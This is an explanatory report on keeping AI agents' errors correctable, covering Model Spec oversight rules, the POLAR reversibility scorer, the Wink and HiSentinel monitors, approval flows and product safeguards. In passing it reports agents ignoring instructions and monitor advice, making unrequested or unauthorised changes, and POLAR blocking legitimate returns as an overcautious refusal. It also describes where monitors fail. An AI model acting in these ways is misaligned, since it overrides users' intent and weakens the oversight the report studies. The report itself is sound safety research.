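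Making actions easier to undo can be worthwhile even if it leads to more errors. Suppose it reduces the harm per error from $5,000 to $500 but raises the error rate from 2% to 10%. The expected loss per action falls from $100 to $50. However, if 10% of corrections come too late and those errors still cost $5,000, the average harm per error is $950 and the expected loss is $95, nearly erasing the benefit. A company that adds an undo button therefore needs to track both how often the agent makes mistakes and how often people undo them in time.

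## What do developers do now to keep agents' errors correctable?

Developers write rules for their models, run software that checks agents' actions, ask people for approval, and build limits into their products. Most tests of these measures count how often an agent finishes its task, which is only indirect evidence of how much harm the measures prevent.

### Written rules for agents

OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public document about how they should behave. The *Model Spec* (2025) requires an agent to agree on a scope with the user before starting a long task. The scope sets out what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must ask the user. In one example, the agent offers to book a business trip to London within 24 hours for at most $4,000, and waits for the user's answer.

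Each scope also needed a shutdown timer. When it ran out, the agent would stop until somebody confirmed a new scope. A timer limits the harm even from an error nobody has noticed. In the earlier billing example, a two-hour timer would have stopped the agent after 400 wrong charges instead of 1,300, unless somebody had renewed the scope without checking the agent's work.

OpenAI also told agents to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, especially those they can reverse themselves. This should shorten the repair delay, because the agent doesn't have to wait for the user. Before an irreversible action, the agent could make a backup, try the action in a dry run, or write down how to limit the damage. If a user asks it to delete six months of promotional emails, the recommended response is to offer to archive them instead.

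These rules limit how long an agent works, but they don't require it to estimate how long a mistake would go uncorrected. An agent that followed them could still make the heating error described earlier, which is easy to reverse but may go unnoticed all night.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the guidelines for how its models should behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revision adds a rule on human oversight that no instruction in a conversation can override. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, which compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), models must now cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut them down, even if the model is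 confident that it is right. They must not hide relevant information or obstruct a correction. The previous version already barred models from trying to escape shutdown, but it had no separate rule about cooperating.

This rule addresses stop delay. If agents followed it reliably, a user whose agent was deleting emails could stop it from a phone instead of having to get to a computer.

OpenAI weakened the rule on side effects in its Model Spec. Users can now explicitly override it, which they couldn't do before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but also reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent still needs explicit and specific permission for some side effects, such as a large burden that the user's request didn't imply, or harm to other people beyond what social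 norms allow. If the user gives that permission, the people who would be harmed may have no say.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character more. A rule such as "stop when told to" is easier to test than a careful character, but the latter may help more in situations nobody foresaw. Either approach works only as well as the training behind it. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as the German news site KIberblick notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

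### Scoring whether an action can be undone

Developers can also check reversibility outside the model. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system that looks for a way to undo each change before an agent makes it. A person first lists the tools that make changes and records how to reverse each one. The person also gives most entries a confidence value, c, between 0 and 1. POLAR then scores each proposed action:

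| How the action can be undone | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | c |
| A tool reverses it if some condition holds | c if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A tool makes up for part of the effect | c × (1 − the share lost) |
| It permanently uses something up | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

If the agent proposes several actions together, POLAR uses the lowest of their scores. It blocks any change that scores below 0.80 or that it has no complete way to undo. Suppose c is 0.95 and cancelling a booking would lose 10% of its value. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent can go ahead. If cancelling would lose 20%, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking.

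The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks with six fairly small models. An agent's score for a task ranged from 0 to 1:

| Type of task | Models that improved | Models that did not | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 | 2 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 | 5 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 | 3 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

POLAR helped in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it improved the four weaker models and made the two strongest worse. An agent that often makes wrong changes may score better simply because it makes fewer of them, while a more reliable agent loses changes that would have been right.

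Refusing hard-to-reverse actions regardless of who asked for them may also block legitimate requests. In the retail results for one model, POLAR blocked 150 attempts to return goods and 103 attempts to exchange them. Customers often want these services, but the researchers did not check which of the attempts were legitimate.

It is also unclear whether the scoring helped. In a separate experiment on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues kept only the exact-reversal category. No airline tool belonged to it, so the system refused almost every change. Its task scores rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown an advantage over refusing everything, and that task scores do not directly measure prevented harm.

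POLAR also leaves out the correction delay. It checks whether a condition holds when the agent acts, but not whether it will still hold when somebody finds the mistake. A flight with 24 hours of free cancellation would count as reversible at the time of booking, even if the traveller checks bookings only once a week.

### Correcting an agent while it works

An automatic checker can notice some errors sooner than a person would. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for coding agents at Meta. A language model flagged misbehavior in about 29% of roughly 43,000 real sessions. The agents ignored instructions in 16% of sessions, repeatedly misused tools in 14%, made changes nobody had asked for in 7% and got stuck in loops in 5%. Some sessions had more than one problem.

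Wink reads the agent's recent work every few steps. When it finds a problem, it adds advice, hidden from the user, to the agent's conversation. For example, if an agent keeps reading the same unchanged file, the advice is to use the copy it already has. The agent keeps working during these checks, so they don't slow it down, but an error can take effect before the advice arrives.

The researchers report that agents recovered in 91% of sessions where Wink intervened once and 79% of those where it intervened several times. These figures probably overstate Wink's effectiveness. A language model judged whether the agent had stopped the particular misbehaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, which an agent could do without undoing its earlier mistakes. An agent that had edited the wrong files, for instance, could count as recovered while the unwanted edits were still there.

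Some agents would have recovered without help, so comparing agents with and without Wink's help is more informative. In one experiment, Wink checked some sessions silently and gave advice in others. It detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of the silent checks and 15.1% of the others, a reduction of about a fifth. In a 15-day trial that split Meta's users into two groups, engineers in the group with Wink intervened 4.2% less often, a modest reduction.

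When agents did not recover, it was most often because they ignored the advice. Advice is therefore a weak safeguard for payments and deletions, which the software needs to be able to block.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSentinel, a small language model that checks each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out. HiSentinel can let the action proceed, block it and suggest a correction, or pause the agent until a person answers a question.

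The researchers cite a separate analysis that shows why early checks matter. It covered 1,184 failed runs in which agents worked by typing commands. Half had made their decisive error by the seventh step and could no longer recover by about the twelfth. The first visible failure typically came only around the sixteenth step, about four steps after the correction window had closed. Monitoring the runs as they unfolded caught at most 8.7% of failures in time.

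The researchers trained HiSentinel on recordings of past coding sessions. A larger model with access to what happened after each action judged whether somebody should have stepped in. HiSentinel learned to imitate these judgments using only what was known before the action. It also learned from labels from another AI system. People checked that system's recommendations to step in and rejected a quarter of them.

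The researchers then compared HiSentinel with two other checkers on 50 programming tasks, using the agent Qwen3-Coder:

| Checker | Interventions | Beneficial interventions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15 |
| A similar small model with instructions but no special training | 24 | 1 | 16 |
| Feedback every five steps | 284 | 3 | 10 |
| HiSentinel | 242 | 109 | 22 |

Of HiSentinel's other interventions, 106 made no difference and 27 were harmful. Frequent intervention can be worse than none. In the comparison, feedback every five steps reduced the number of solved tasks by a third.

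The gain of seven tasks is less secure than it might seem from the number of interventions. "Beneficial" was a judgment about whether each intervention made sense at the time. Only eight tasks went from unsolved to solved, and one went from solved to unsolved. An otherwise identical version of HiSentinel that reused some earlier calculations to save effort solved 18 tasks instead of 22. The gain was also smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, which went from 30 solved tasks to 33.

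HiSentinel also increases the number of tokens processed per task. With Qwen3-Coder, the agent and checker together processed about 430,000, compared with 290,000 for the agent alone. The increase may be worthwhile for a solved programming task, but it could be wasteful if most of the agent's actions are easy to undo.

A larger limitation is that HiSentinel steps in to help the agent complete its task, so it may let through a harmful action that doesn't interfere with the task. Agents in the office tests described earlier sometimes made unauthorised changes while achieving the user's goal, and a checker trained for task completion would be unlikely to stop such changes.

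### Making good use of human approval

Holloran (2026), a software developer, points out in the blog post *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* that agent frameworks now let programmers add a request for approval with a single setting. Whether the request protects anyone depends on what the reviewer sees, which actions require approval, and what the agent does afterwards.

Holloran recommends showing reviewers the details of the action, not the model's description of it. Suppose an agent asks to "remove old test data", but its command would delete the live customer database. A reviewer who sees only the description would probably approve it. Holloran also recommends choosing which actions need approval by how much damage they could do rather than by which tool the agent uses, because the same email tool can send a note to a colleague or a contract to 5,000 customers.

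Waghmare and Sufi's replay produced 1.6 review requests per ordinary run. At that rate, an office whose agents complete 50 runs a day would get 80 requests. A manager with half an hour for them would have about 22 seconds for each, which is enough to check a recipient's name but not to read a contract. OpenAI warned in its 2025 rules that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically.

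HiSentinel could save reviewers' time by separating errors the agent can fix from problems that need a person. On held-out examples, it scored 93 out of 100 for recognising when to pause for a person and 66 for recognising when to redirect the agent. Each score combines the share of the right moments it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. But many of the pause examples came from moments when a coding agent had asked a developer a question, so the pause score doesn't show how well HiSentinel would recognise a dangerous deletion that the agent didn't ask about.

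HiSentinel also helped on tasks with important details missing. Qwen3-Coder solved 33 of 100 with HiSentinel and 23 without it. In that test, answering a well-chosen question could make the difference between failing and solving a task, which makes it a good use of a person's time.

Automatic checkers can also create work for people. Nanda and colleagues found that when Wink corrected an agent for departing from its instructions, the agent sometimes stopped to ask the user what to do. The researchers thought the corrections were justified, but did not want users to have to reply more often.

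Software also has to interpret the reviewer's answer correctly. One version of POLAR searches the user's recent messages for a word that signals agreement, and asks for confirmation if it finds none. Kang and colleagues have not tested how reliably this works and warn about negation in different languages. A simple word search could mistake "yes, I saw the offer, but don't book it" for approval.

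A reviewer may also need choices other than yes and no. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six further responses to an agent's action:

- Pause it.
- Pass the decision to a person.
- Reduce what the agent has permission to do.
- Change the details of the action.
- Postpone it until some condition holds.
- Roll back an effect that has already happened.

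A reviewer could cut a mass email's list to ten customers, or postpone sending it until a colleague has checked the price, instead of rejecting it. Tallam has tested the part of the system that makes these decisions, but not the whole system with working agents. That part takes millionths of a second, which matters little if the decision then waits eight hours for a manager.

Approval rules are also more reliable when software outside the model enforces them. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes building a personal assistant whose surrounding software controls what it can change. An instruction in the conversation may be lost when the system shortens a long exchange, or the model may misinterpret it. Software that blocks any unconfirmed deletion works even if the model doesn't ask for confirmation.

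### Products that leave more time for correction

Product designers can make errors easier to correct without knowing in advance which actions will be wrong. Each of the common measures changes a different part of the problem:

| Measure | How it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Nothing takes effect until a person sends or publishes it | The person approves without reading |
| Delayed deletion | The correction window lasts longer | Nobody notices before it closes |
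| Separate backups | The agent cannot destroy the copy needed for repair | The backup is too old, or nobody knows it exists |
| Rate limits | Harm builds up more slowly | One action does all the damage |
| Staged release | An error reaches fewer people at first | It appears only in cases outside the first group |
| A central stop control | The stop delay is shorter | The error has already done its harm |

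The clearest change after an incident came from Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database and added a 48-hour window for reversing deletions made through its API. That would have been more than enough for PocketOS, which noticed its loss within minutes, but not for a company whose agent deleted something at 5 p.m. on Friday and whose staff noticed at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. Railway doesn't seem to have published how many deletions customers have since reversed.

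A backup protects against an agent's errors only if the agent lacks permission to delete it. A company can ensure this by giving its agent an account that can create backups but not delete them. The company also needs to practise restoring backups, so that staff know what they can recover after an error.

Rate limits help when an agent repeats a small error many times. The accounting agent that spent about $50,000 on 15,000 requests paid roughly $3.33 for each. A limit of 500 requests an hour would have kept the first hour's cost to about $1,700. But the limit would also slow the agent when it had a good reason to make more requests, so staff need a way to raise it.

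In a staged release, a company tries a new agent on a small group before giving it to everyone. If the faulty billing agent had handled only 5% of accounts, it would have wrongly charged 10 accounts an hour instead of 200, or 65 in the six and a half hours before staff stopped it. Fewer affected customers would also mean fewer complaints, so staff might take longer to notice the error. Even if they took 12 hours to notice it and half an hour to stop it, the agent would have wrongly charged only 125 accounts, compared with 1,300 under the full release.

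OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited group of employees a model that could work for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. This is good evidence that a limited release can reveal errors that tests don't, although that depends on the first users noticing them.

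For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines isolated working environments, automatic review and detailed monitoring. It has also built a system for its research work that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the control system itself fails. At Knight Capital, where losses averaged more than $10 million a minute, a 35-second stop would have saved most of the money if staff had decided to use it soon after the market opened. But the 35 seconds don't include the time a person or monitoring system takes to notice the problem and decide to act.
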